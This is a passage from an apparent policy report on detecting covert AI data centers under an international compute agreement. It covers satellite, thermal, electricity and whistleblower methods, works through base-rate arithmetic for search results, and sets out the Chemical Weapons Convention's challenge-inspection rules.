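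The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. To convert power to compute, they also usually have to infer which chips the owner was installing at the time.

The catalog's coverage roughly tripled in about a year. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cited dates from its launch, when it had only 13 sites, all American, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the catalog's coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

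None of this is strong evidence about hidden sites. Epoch AI looks for the biggest data centers first, mostly in the United States, and with some exceptions includes only those that opened in 2024 or later. Most of the compute missing from its catalog is therefore at sites it hasn't looked for or doesn't intend to list. The first step of its search would miss a secret data center because nobody would announce it. Epoch AI expects to miss some sites for this reason, and warns that sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute.

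Analysts cannot always identify a large data center by its cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design, which is also in the catalog, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. An ordinary commercial building can therefore hold a very large cluster without the equipment that analysts look for, even when nobody is trying to hide it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

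### More compute per megawatt

Satellites and power meters detect power use, but an agreement limits compute, and newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for computing equipment, or 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt, 2.7 times as many.

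These averages understate the change because they still include the site's older chips. The first building, which opened in 2024, had 40,000 H100-equivalents on 79 MW, or about 500 per megawatt. The fifth, expected in July 2028, should add 401,000 on another 79 MW, or about 5,100 per megawatt, a tenfold increase in a little over four years.

Suppose satellites can find any site with at least 10 MW of computing equipment. At Omaha's current average efficiency, a site just below that limit could hold 8,400 H100-equivalents and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eleven months at 40% utilization. At the projected 2028 average, it could hold 22,900 and finish in about four months. If all its chips were as efficient as those in the fifth building, it could hold 51,000 and finish in about two months. To keep the amount of compute that could go undetected from growing, searchers would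 have to find sites that used less and less power, while cooling equipment was also becoming harder to recognize.

These are projections for one site that uses Google's own chips, so the exact figures won't apply elsewhere. The trend also helps a violator only if they can get new chips, because hardware hidden before an agreement began wouldn't become more efficient. Tracking new chips also makes satellite searches more useful, because it keeps the most efficient hardware away from hidden sites.

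### Thermal images

Thermal images can show whether the cooling equipment visible in ordinary photographs is running. Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) describes a thermal image that the satellite company SatVu took of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Its 3.5-meter resolution was enough to show the cooling systems and substations separately. Like photographs, thermal images need no permission, and they also work at night. SatVu says a future group of satellites could take images of the same site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK.

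Many sites that have nothing to do with AI are also hot, including the steelworks, cement kilns and oil and gas facilities that SatVu hopes to monitor with the same technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes during the day, since the chips run constantly. This might exclude an office or a shop, but not a bitcoin mine, which also runs day and night. Because the mine in Rockdale is one of the largest in the United States, the picture doesn't show how small a site the method could detect.

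### Electricity records

Utilities record electricity use every hour or every 15 minutes on about 85% of American commercial meters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated how small a cluster these readings could reveal. Sixteen H100s, the most that could go unregistered under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, draw about 16 kW including their servers, or 26 kW with cooling. That is as much as 20 American households use, so they would be obvious on a home's meter.

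Many businesses use that much power, but few use it as steadily as a cluster that trains around the clock, which stays close to its peak load. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is only about half of their peak. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW (the load of about 30 H100s), only six had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month. In a model of all American commercial buildings, only about eight out of 492,000 did. If the measured share held for the whole country, there would be about 3,700. The higher number seems more likely, since cold stores and telephone exchanges also run day and night, but inspectors could visit even that many.

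Koopmanschap and Barten say that a steady load of 100 kW has no distinguishing signature because millions of American businesses have similar ones. Parshall's figures contradict them and are more convincing. Only about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, so there can't be millions with a steady load of 100 kW.

Utilities have also found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power leaving its substations with the total on its customers' meters and looked for the source of the difference. Parshall estimates that around 4,000 sites each used 20 to 40 kW, about as much as sixteen H100s with cooling. BC Hydro eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

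The same comparison could reveal a cluster connected without a meter. In measurements from the Caltech campus, a 26 kW load would stand out at five to seven times the background noise when it switched on. Parshall also argues that the rhythm of training, which Kimpson and colleagues detected with a meter at the data center, would be recognizable further up the grid.

Electricity records are much less useful if the cluster shares a meter with a larger business. About 235,000 American sites use so much power that a cluster of sixteen H100s wouldn't stand out, so inspectors would have to visit some of them. A violator would need about 130 such clusters to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years. Parshall calculates that fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within the two years, assuming that a visit to a site with a cluster always reveals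 it. This is feasible, since the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

The number of visits needed depends heavily on the training threshold. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the violator would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. The draft agreement from which Parshall takes the limit of sixteen chips bans training above 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, two clusters would be enough for a run of that size, and inspectors would need more than 90,000 visits a year. Random visits are therefore a reasonable way to look for a large network of small clusters, but they are impractical when there are only a couple.

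Getting permission to use electricity data is the other difficulty. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. American law gives businesses less protection than households from such searches, but other countries have different rules. Parshall assumes the data are trustworthy and leaves out sites that generate their own power. Both choices are reasonable for a government looking for private violators on its own territory, but foreign inspectors would have to get the data from a utility the suspected government might control.

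### Permits and purchases

Air quality permits can also reveal data centers. American data centers normally need these permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often give the number and capacity of the generators, the owner, the address and even blueprints. Many local authorities put the applications online. They can link a building in a satellite image to a company, which the image alone can't do. But hospitals and factories have backup generators too, and permitting practices differ greatly between countries. A government that wanted to keep its own data center secret could withhold the permits.

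Purchase records are harder to get because suppliers or their governments have to hand them over. Records of chips are more informative than records of chillers or transformers, which many kinds of businesses buy. Banks hold related information, and Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring. Here too, most of the companies flagged would be legitimate.

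### The case for relying on people

An employee knows what a building is for even if it looks ordinary from above, which is a large part of the case for putting more effort into people than into overhead images. Baker and colleagues describe six main verification methods, any one of which could in principle be enough if fully developed. Three of them rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. These need no new technology, whereas monitoring devices for chips need years of further work.

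Scher supports this with a catalog of 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research. Eight target covert projects, and most of those involve getting information from or about people. They include whistleblowers, interviews, lie detection, two kinds of intelligence gathering, and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project or owners willing to sell it chips. Whistleblowers rank first in the catalog's informal ranking.

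Research is especially hard to detect by physical means. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents of compute. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower program needs a secure way to report and a reason to take the risk. Scher would model the incentive on the American program for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People who report on their own government may need asylum more than money, and Scher would extend it to their families. Some legal protection already exists in the EU, where the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the act.

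The value of such a program depends on how many people know about the violation and how likely each is to report it. Suppose that each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. Small projects are therefore harder to discover this way, as they are by satellite, but here the reason is that fewer people could report them.

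Whistleblower reports can be false, just as an innocent building can look like a data center. A dismissed employee may lie out of spite, or an honest one may misunderstand a legal but confidential project. A large reward would encourage both kinds of false report. Inspectors can at least ask a whistleblower for details, such as an address or photographs, and check them before accusing anyone.

### Interviews and employment records

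Inspectors can interview researchers and officials and compare their accounts, rather than wait for somebody to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple to carry out but can't say how well they work, because that depends on how well the people involved in a covert project lie. Lie detectors are little help so far because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA requires them for all its staff. Scher would treat even a weak result as a reason to investigate further, which would put many nervous but innocent researchers under investigation.

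Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would also monitor where AI researchers work, which could show that a group of specialists had left their jobs at about the same time. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI, although the number could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Tens of thousands of people are few enough to track if their governments or employers supply the records.

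Employment records would probably be least useful soon after the agreement began, when inspectors needed them most. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If so, most frontier AI researchers would change jobs or projects during this period, just when a covert project would be recruiting. Some would go into finance or defense and have good reasons not to talk about their work. The records would be more useful a few years later, once people had settled into new jobs.

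### Intelligence

National intelligence agencies can work without permission, and they produced several of the most important leads in the nuclear cases. They can recruit a source inside a project or break into its computers. Intercepting a data center's communications is less promising, because the distinctive traffic of a training run mostly stays inside the building. Some physical methods work only near the site. For example, sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment can help confirm that an underground facility exists, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't think they can be used to search for one.

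Scher expects AI projects to be harder to find than weapons programs have been, because chips and data centers are their only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Intelligence agencies' findings are also hard to share. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties have trouble verifying them, and an agency may refuse to explain how it knows something for fear of exposing a source.

### When the state controls the staff

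All these methods work best against a company that is hiding something from its own government. Its employees can go to the police, and the law will usually be on their side. A government that runs the project itself can choose people for their loyalty, forbid them to travel and threaten their families. In the earlier example, if this cut each of the 500 people's chance of talking within a year from 0.5% to 0.05%, the chance of a report in that time would drop from 92% to 22%. The 0.5% was an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure for a secret state project in either the United States or China.

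Scher suggests that national leaders publicly order their officials to report violations, even those that a superior has ordered. This could help against a rogue ministry or military unit. It would do little if the leader had approved the project, since everyone involved would know that the order wasn't serious. Interviews would have the same weakness if the government chose who was available or had an official in the room. Scher proposes that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but this would also discourage the researcher from saying anything.

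Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. That would make covert projects even harder to find, because AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. People would still have to maintain the chips. Parshall estimates that every sixteen chips need about one hands-on repair a year, or nearly two a day for a cluster of 10,000. A government could probably find enough loyal technicians to do this.

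## What a warning signal or a clean search is worth when hidden sites are rare

When a building has the right cooling equipment or a suspiciously steady electrical load, the chance that it is a covert data center depends on how good that signal is and how many other buildings give the same one. Covert data centers are presumably very rare, so most of the buildings that even a good method flags will be false positives.

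The base rate is the share of candidate sites that are violating. Sensitivity is the chance that a method flags a violating site, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an innocent one. Once a site is flagged, inspectors want to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged sites that are violating. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, but a method that flags 90% of violating sites can still be wrong about nearly 99% of the sites it flags.

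### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a result is if there is a violation than if there is none. It equals the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate when a method flags a site, and (1 − sensitivity) divided by (1 − false-alarm rate) when it doesn't. A ratio above one raises the estimated probability of a violation, a ratio below one lowers it, and a ratio of one leaves it unchanged.

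### One covert site among 1,325

Suppose there are 1,325 candidate sites, exactly one of which is covert, and a detection method has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The site count is the top of a published range for the number of large data centers. Nobody has measured either rate for hidden data centers.

The method has a 90% chance of flagging the covert site, but it also flags 5% of the 1,324 innocent sites, or about 66. A flagged site is therefore still almost certainly innocent, with about a 1.3% chance of being the covert one. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a site is covert by the likelihood ratio, 90/5 = 18, which raises them from 1:1,324 to 18:1,324.

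If a second, independent signal with the same error rates also flags the site, the odds rise by another factor of 18, and the chance that the site is covert reaches about 20%. A third such signal raises it to about 81%. But all three signals would go off at only 73% of covert sites (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so if inspectors choose to require all three, they will miss more than a quarter of those sites.

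| Rule for flagging a site | Chance of flagging the covert site | Innocent sites flagged, of 1,324 | Chance that a flagged site is covert | The same chance with 30,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90% | 66 | 1.3% | 0.06% |
| Both of two signals | 81% | 3 | 20% | 1% |
| At least one of three | 99.9% | 189 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 10 | 9% | 0.4% |
| All three | 73% | 0.2 | 81% | 16% |

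The last column uses 30,000 candidates, an upper estimate for the number of data centers above 100 kilowatts. A site on that longer list is probably innocent even if all three signals flag it. For the shorter list, inspecting sites flagged by at least two of the three signals looks like the best rule if inspectors are able to check ten innocent sites, since it would miss only 3% of covert ones.

Raising the sensitivity of a single signal from 90% to 100% would increase its predictive value only from 1.3% to 1.5%. Lowering the false-alarm rate could help more. For half of the flags to be right, that rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.07%, or roughly one false alarm for every 1,500 innocent sites.

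The example assumes that a covert site exists, which is what inspectors are trying to find out. If there is only a 20% chance that one of the 1,325 sites is covert, the probabilities are lower, at 0.3% for a site with one flag and about 47% for a site with three.

### How many candidates there are

Koopmanschap and Barten take their data center counts from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), which gives them all as 70% confidence ranges. Pilz and Heim estimated that there are 110 to 225 sites above 100 MW by adding up the data centers that big technology companies report and comparing the result with the industry's power consumption. They estimated that there are 225 to 1,100 sites between 10 and 100 MW, and an industry expert told them this was probably the right order of magnitude. The overall range of 335 to 1,325 adds the endpoints of these two ranges.

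Their best guess was about 500 candidates in total, so the main example uses a high figure. With 500, one flag would be right 3.5% of the time, and three flags on the same site would be right 92% of the time.

The count that includes small sites, 10,000 to 30,000, is rougher. Pilz and Heim compared it with three commercial sources. One reported just under 5,000 data centers. The other two mainly covered colocation sites, where customers rent space for their own hardware. They imply totals of about 5,500 and 21,250 if colocation sites make up 40% of all data centers, as Pilz and Heim assumed. Two of the three figures are well below 10,000, but Pilz and Heim expected such sources to miss many sites, especially in China and among smaller companies that run their own data centers.

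These counts date from July 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so some of today's biggest data centers did not exist when Pilz and Heim made them. They thought global capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year even if demand for AI surged. If the number of large sites had grown that fast for three years, the upper estimate would now be about 3,600, and three signals that agree would be right 62% of the time instead of 81%.

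The counts also leave out innocent sites that aren't data centers. The 137 known American cryptocurrency mines have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten add smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses to the list of places with heavy continuous loads. These sites lower a method's predictive value only if the method flags them. A smelter could easily look suspicious in electricity records, but an analyst looking for big cooling towers beside a small building would probably ignore it.

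### When one innocent site sets off every alarm

The increase from 1.3% to 81% in the main example requires the three signals to be independent, meaning that a false alarm from one signal at an innocent site does not make a false alarm from another more likely.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual signals and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power, and vice versa. This is a good reason to think a violator would have trouble hiding from both, but it doesn't show that the false alarms are independent. False alarms from heat and power clearly aren't, because almost all the electricity a site uses turns into heat, so a cryptocurrency mine would set off both alarms.

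Suppose 20 of the 1,324 innocent sites are cryptocurrency mines, and every mine sets off all three alarms. Each method still flags 66 innocent sites, including the 20 mines, so a test of any single method would show the same 5% false-alarm rate. But about 20 innocent sites remain on the list after three signals, and the chance that a listed site is covert is 3.5% rather than 81%. With only two signals, it would be 3.6%. The third signal makes the list slightly worse because it removes hardly any innocent sites and sometimes misses the covert one.

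Different methods can also miss the same sites. If three methods each miss 10% of covert sites and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same site only one time in a thousand. If they all fail on the same sites, perhaps because those sites are small or underground, they will miss one in ten. MIRI argues that its methods for catching a secret network of small clusters would together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep one hidden. That is plausible if the methods fail for different reasons, as chip tracking and whistleblower reports probably would. It would be much less convincing if the methods all relied on detecting heat.

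Inspectors therefore gain most by combining unrelated kinds of evidence. If a whistleblower's report is false, the building's cooling equipment is unlikely to be the reason. Whistleblowers can also help where physical signals fail. Baker and colleagues think they could be effective even against work spread over relatively small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some ways of detecting underground sites may not distinguish a data center from other construction. If a satellite has already photographed the digging, a sensor that confirms it adds almost no evidence about what the tunnel is for. Reports from two intelligence agencies may not be independent either, because both could come from the same informant.

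### How declarations shorten the list

Declarations make every signal more useful because they account for most of the candidate sites. Suppose 1,225 of the 1,325 sites are on the register, and inspectors have confirmed that they are what their owners say. If the covert site is among the other 100, the odds for each of those start at 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1,324. A site flagged by one signal then has a 15% chance of being covert, and a site flagged by two has a 77% chance. The first signal flags about five innocent sites instead of 66. In this example, a good register helps almost as much as another independent signal.

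This is consistent with the argument that visits to declared sites can't show whether a declaration is complete. Ruling out 1,225 buildings doesn't change the probability that a hidden site exists, but it leaves fewer places where one could be.

If inspectors cross off a listed data center without checking it for extra rooms, they may miss a covert cluster inside it. Paper mills and cryptocurrency mines would also remain among the unexplained sites, because an AI agreement would not normally require them to register. The parties could fix this by agreeing to list every large, steady user of electricity, but the owners would probably object.

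### Error rates for hidden sites

The 5% false-alarm rate is fairly easy to test. Nearly all candidate sites are innocent, so inspectors can run the method on a random sample, visit the sites it flags, and count the mistakes. The 90% sensitivity is much harder to test because there is no collection of confirmed covert data centers to try the method on. The satellite classifier has the same problem.

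If concealment cuts the sensitivity of each of the three methods from 90% to 30% and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, each likelihood ratio drops from 18 to 6. A site that sets off all three alarms then has a 14% chance of being covert instead of 81%, and fewer than 3% of covert sites would set off all three.

Governments had a similar argument over nuclear tests. A country can muffle the seismic signal of an underground explosion by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that opponents of a complete test ban made the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging such a cavity and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but they couldn't settle scientifically how much risk was acceptable.

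For AI, Daley suggests having independent teams test the methods against agreed kinds of evasion, publish the conclusions with their uncertainty, and keep sensitive details secret. To test searches for hidden data centers, a government could set up a few mock covert sites on its own territory and see how many a search team finds. This would be much better than testing only on known sites, though it would still measure sensitivity only to the tricks the testers thought of. The sample would also be small, so if a team found nine out of ten mock sites, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 60% to 99%.

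### What a search that finds nothing is worth

A clean search is also evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its value. Suppose governments think there is a 20% chance that a country has a covert site, and a search would find it 70% of the time. For simplicity, assume that investigators resolve all false alarms. A country without a covert site then always gets a clean result, while a country with one gets a clean result 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.3, so a clean search lowers the odds of a covert site from 0.25 to 0.075, and the probability from 20% to about 7%.

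If a search would find a covert site only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that one exists from 20% to 18%. A more thorough search that also found nothing could look the same in a press release, so a clean result means little unless the searchers also estimate how likely they were to find a site if there was one.

| Chance that the search finds a covert site | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
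|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |
| 70% | 1.6% | 7% | 23% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 5% |

The first row describes visits to declared sites only, assuming they provide no information about other places. A clean result is then equally likely whether or not the country has a covert site elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the 20% prior stays at 20% however many visits inspectors make.

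The ratio may be a little below one, because declared sites sometimes yield leads. In the earlier example, fifty visits had a 39% chance of finding a lead to a hidden site. If they found nothing, the chance of a covert site would fall from 20% to 13%. The ratio could also be slightly above one, because a government with something to hide might keep unusually careful records at its declared sites, while honest governments make clerical errors. If 95% of cheating governments had a spotless record and only 90% of honest ones did, a spotless record would raise the chance of a covert site from 20% to 21%. This effect is tiny and speculative, but it means that a spotless record isn't necessarily reassuring.

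Repeating a search helps only if the second search could find what the first missed. If two independent searches, each with a sensitivity of 70%, both find nothing, the chance of a hidden site falls from 20% to about 2%. But if the first search missed a site because it was inside an ordinary-looking warehouse, a second search of the same kind of imagery will miss it too, and the chance stays near 7%, where the first search left it.

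Finding no news about a hidden data center is hardly evidence against one, because nobody would announce it. Silence from people who might know about it can be much more informative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews can add confidence that no secret work is going on. How much they add depends on how likely someone would be to talk if there were such work. In the earlier example of a 500-person project, the chance of at least one report within a year was 92%, so a year of silence would lower a 20% suspicion to 2%. Silence is less reassuring the more tightly a government controls its staff. If government threats cut each person's chance of talking to a tenth of what it was, a year of silence would lower the same 20% suspicion only to 16%.

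### Where the starting probability comes from

The 20% is also an assumption, and there is no record of past compute agreements from which to calculate a better figure. Estimates of what a covert project could achieve don't supply one, because they don't measure how likely a government is to attempt it. For example, a comment under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the group's estimate, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before a deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

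Two governments can therefore read the same search results and disagree. After a clean search with 70% sensitivity, a government that initially put the chance of a covert site at 5% would lower it to 1.6%, and one that started at 50% would lower it to 23%. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 for both. A technical body could report that ratio, with its uncertainty, and leave each government to apply it to its own initial estimate. This would keep inspectors out of arguments about motives, which they have no special ability to settle.

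Governments also have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about acceptable doubt rather than seismologists' estimates. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

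### The same arithmetic in computer security

Software that watches computer networks for break-ins has the same problem with rare events. Axelsson analyzed it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), starting with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

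Axelsson then imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log entries a day and has two attempted break-ins, each affecting about ten entries, so only one entry in 50,000 is part of an attack. Even if the software detects every attack, its false-alarm rate must be one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it detects 70% of attacks instead, that share falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, even if the software detects every attack. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful such software can be.

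In the tests that Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best came close to the requirement. In the largest test, detection rates fell sharply for kinds of attack that were new to the systems. Searchers who have practiced only on ordinary data centers should probably expect a similar drop when they look for hidden ones.

People also stop paying attention to an alarm that is usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings were false. Axelsson expected this to happen even if staff had time to investigate every alarm. An inspectorate with enough people to check all 66 innocent sites on its list might still check the later ones less carefully.

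The absence of an alarm didn't concern Axelsson, because attacks are so rare that almost every log entry without one is innocent, but this reasoning doesn't carry over well to covert data centers. In the main example, a site that the method doesn't flag is 99.99% likely to be innocent, but it was already 99.92% likely to be innocent before anyone looked. A method that never flagged anything would classify 1,324 of the 1,325 sites correctly and miss the only covert one, so a detector advertised as "99.9% accurate" may be useless.

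A search for buildings is easier than Axelsson's problem in one way, because most buildings stay where they are, while a network produces new events every day. Once inspectors have visited a cold store and seen frozen food, they can leave it off next year's list unless something about it changes. Erbacher, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to Axelsson's argument and called for analyzing false alarms as closely as real detections. If inspectors did this and found that most of their false alarms came from cryptocurrency mines, for example, they could look for something that distinguishes a mine from an AI data center before searching the next country.

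### Ranking sites when follow-up is cheap

A method with a predictive value of 1.3% is still worth using if checking a site takes few resources. Inspectors who checked the 1,325 candidates in random order would need 663 checks on average to reach the covert one. If they start with the sites that the method flags, they have a 90% chance of reaching it within about 67 checks, even though nearly all the flagged sites are false alarms.

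An analyst can make the first check without visiting the site, by buying a sharper image, looking up permits, or finding out who owns the building and what the company sells. If this takes two days per site, 67 sites take 134 working days, a reasonable job for one person. If the desk check is also 90% sensitive, with an independent 5% false-alarm rate, it leaves about three innocent sites for a more expensive check. With 30,000 candidates, the first signal flags about 1,500 innocent sites, and the same desk work would take 13 people a year. A government could still afford that, but about 75 innocent sites would remain for the next stage.

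Each stage also discards some covert sites. If two successive checks each keep 90% of the covert sites that reach them, only 81% remain. Inspectors can reduce this loss by ranking sites instead of sorting them into suspicious and innocent. Some of the intrusion detectors that Axelsson discusses give each event a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. A search team could start with the highest-scoring sites and work down the list until it runs out of time. A site that scored low on one signal would stay on the list and could move up if a whistleblower mentioned it later.

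This reasoning depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Looking up the permits of 66 innocent companies does them little harm, but demanding entry to 66 innocent buildings in a rival country would cause a diplomatic crisis long before inspectors finished the list. Inspectors would therefore need much better odds before demanding entry.

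## Challenge inspections in arms control treaties

Several arms control treaties let inspectors enter a suspected site at short notice. They differ in who can demand the visit, whether other governments can block it, and how long the inspected country has to prepare. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the broadest version, which covers any place in any member country. No government had used it by July 2025, and there is no sign that any has since.

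### How they differ from other inspections

Unlike a routine inspection of a declared site, which implies no suspicion, a challenge inspection takes place because one state suspects another of a violation at a particular place and asks for inspectors to go there. The place does not have to be a declared site.

The IAEA has two other kinds of non-routine visit. It can demand a special inspection when it decides that a state's information is inadequate, even if no other government has made an accusation. It can also use complementary access under the Additional Protocol, and often does so without any particular suspicion.

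### The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It entered into force in 1997 and had 193 members in December 2025, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections, and an Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the OPCW.

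Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request an inspection of "any facility or location" that another member controls. The OPCW's staff can't start one. Members are supposed to ask the accused state for an explanation first, and it has ten days to reply, but they may skip this step and request an inspection immediately.

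*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the detailed rules in Part X of an annex to the convention. A request must name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation. It must also include the information behind the suspicion, although the rules set no minimum standard of proof. The requesting country can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, but the OPCW's Director-General must give it to the inspected country at least 12 hours before the team is due to arrive in that country.

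The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If fewer members vote to stop the inspection, it goes ahead.

The accuser proposes a perimeter for the site. It must run at least 10 meters outside any building and can't cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state can accept it or propose a larger one that encloses it. If they still disagree 24 hours after the inspection team arrives, the state must take the inspectors to its proposed perimeter, where they can negotiate for another 72 hours. If that fails, the state's perimeter becomes final, but inspectors still have the right of access inside the smaller area the accuser proposed.

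The state must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspection team's arrival. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they keep their own logs and take photographs. They can inspect departing vehicles, but they can't search people or private cars. They can also take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 meters wide around the site.

For a site that the state never declared, the deadlines are as follows:

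| Latest time after the team lands | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | The state has begun recording vehicles that leave |
| 36 hours | The inspectors have reached a perimeter |
| 108 hours | The inspectors have access inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 hours | The inspection has ended, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The last figure includes the full 84 hours for the inspection itself. If the state gets the minimum notice and takes all the time allowed, it lets inspectors in five days after learning the location. Nobody has to record departing vehicles for the first 24 hours. The state can record them itself for the next 24 hours, and the inspectors watch for the remaining 72.

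Inspectors can enter declared sites sooner. A challenge team must reach a declared site within 24 hours of landing, and at most of these sites it can enter after a briefing of no more than three hours. That makes 27 hours at the latest, compared with 108 for an undeclared site. For routine inspections, the American Chemical Society gives a limit of 12 hours for getting the team to the site. The timetable is longer for undeclared sites because they may be military bases or private businesses that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and have never prepared for inspectors. But these are also the places where a secret program is most likely to be.

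Within 72 hours of returning, the team submits a preliminary report, which is sent to both governments and the Council. The final report must cover what the inspectors found and how much access the inspected state gave them. The Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused the procedure. If the accuser did, the Council can consider charging it for some of the cost.

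### Managed access

Few governments would accept challenge inspections if a rival could use them to see inside a weapons laboratory. The compromise is managed access, which lets the inspected state hide secrets unrelated to the suspected violation but still requires it to help the inspectors determine whether the violation occurred.

Under Part X, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or allow only one inspector into a particularly secret area. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether certain banned chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present. A company can then keep the recipe for its new drug secret while showing that it isn't making nerve agent.

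Another option is to let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter. If a site has 20 buildings and they may choose five, each building has a 25% chance of a visit. That is low, but the state doesn't know which five the inspectors will pick, so it would have to clean up every building that contained evidence.

In return, the state must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the item is unrelated to the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. It may not use managed access to conceal a violation.

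The two sides would have to negotiate much of this at the site. An inspector who finds a locked room suspicious can't force the door and can only report that the state kept it locked and offered no convincing alternative. Negotiated access works best when the question is narrow and a simple test can answer it. An inspection of computing would need a different list of permitted measures, because covering the machines and logging them off would hide the evidence.

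### The record up to late 2026

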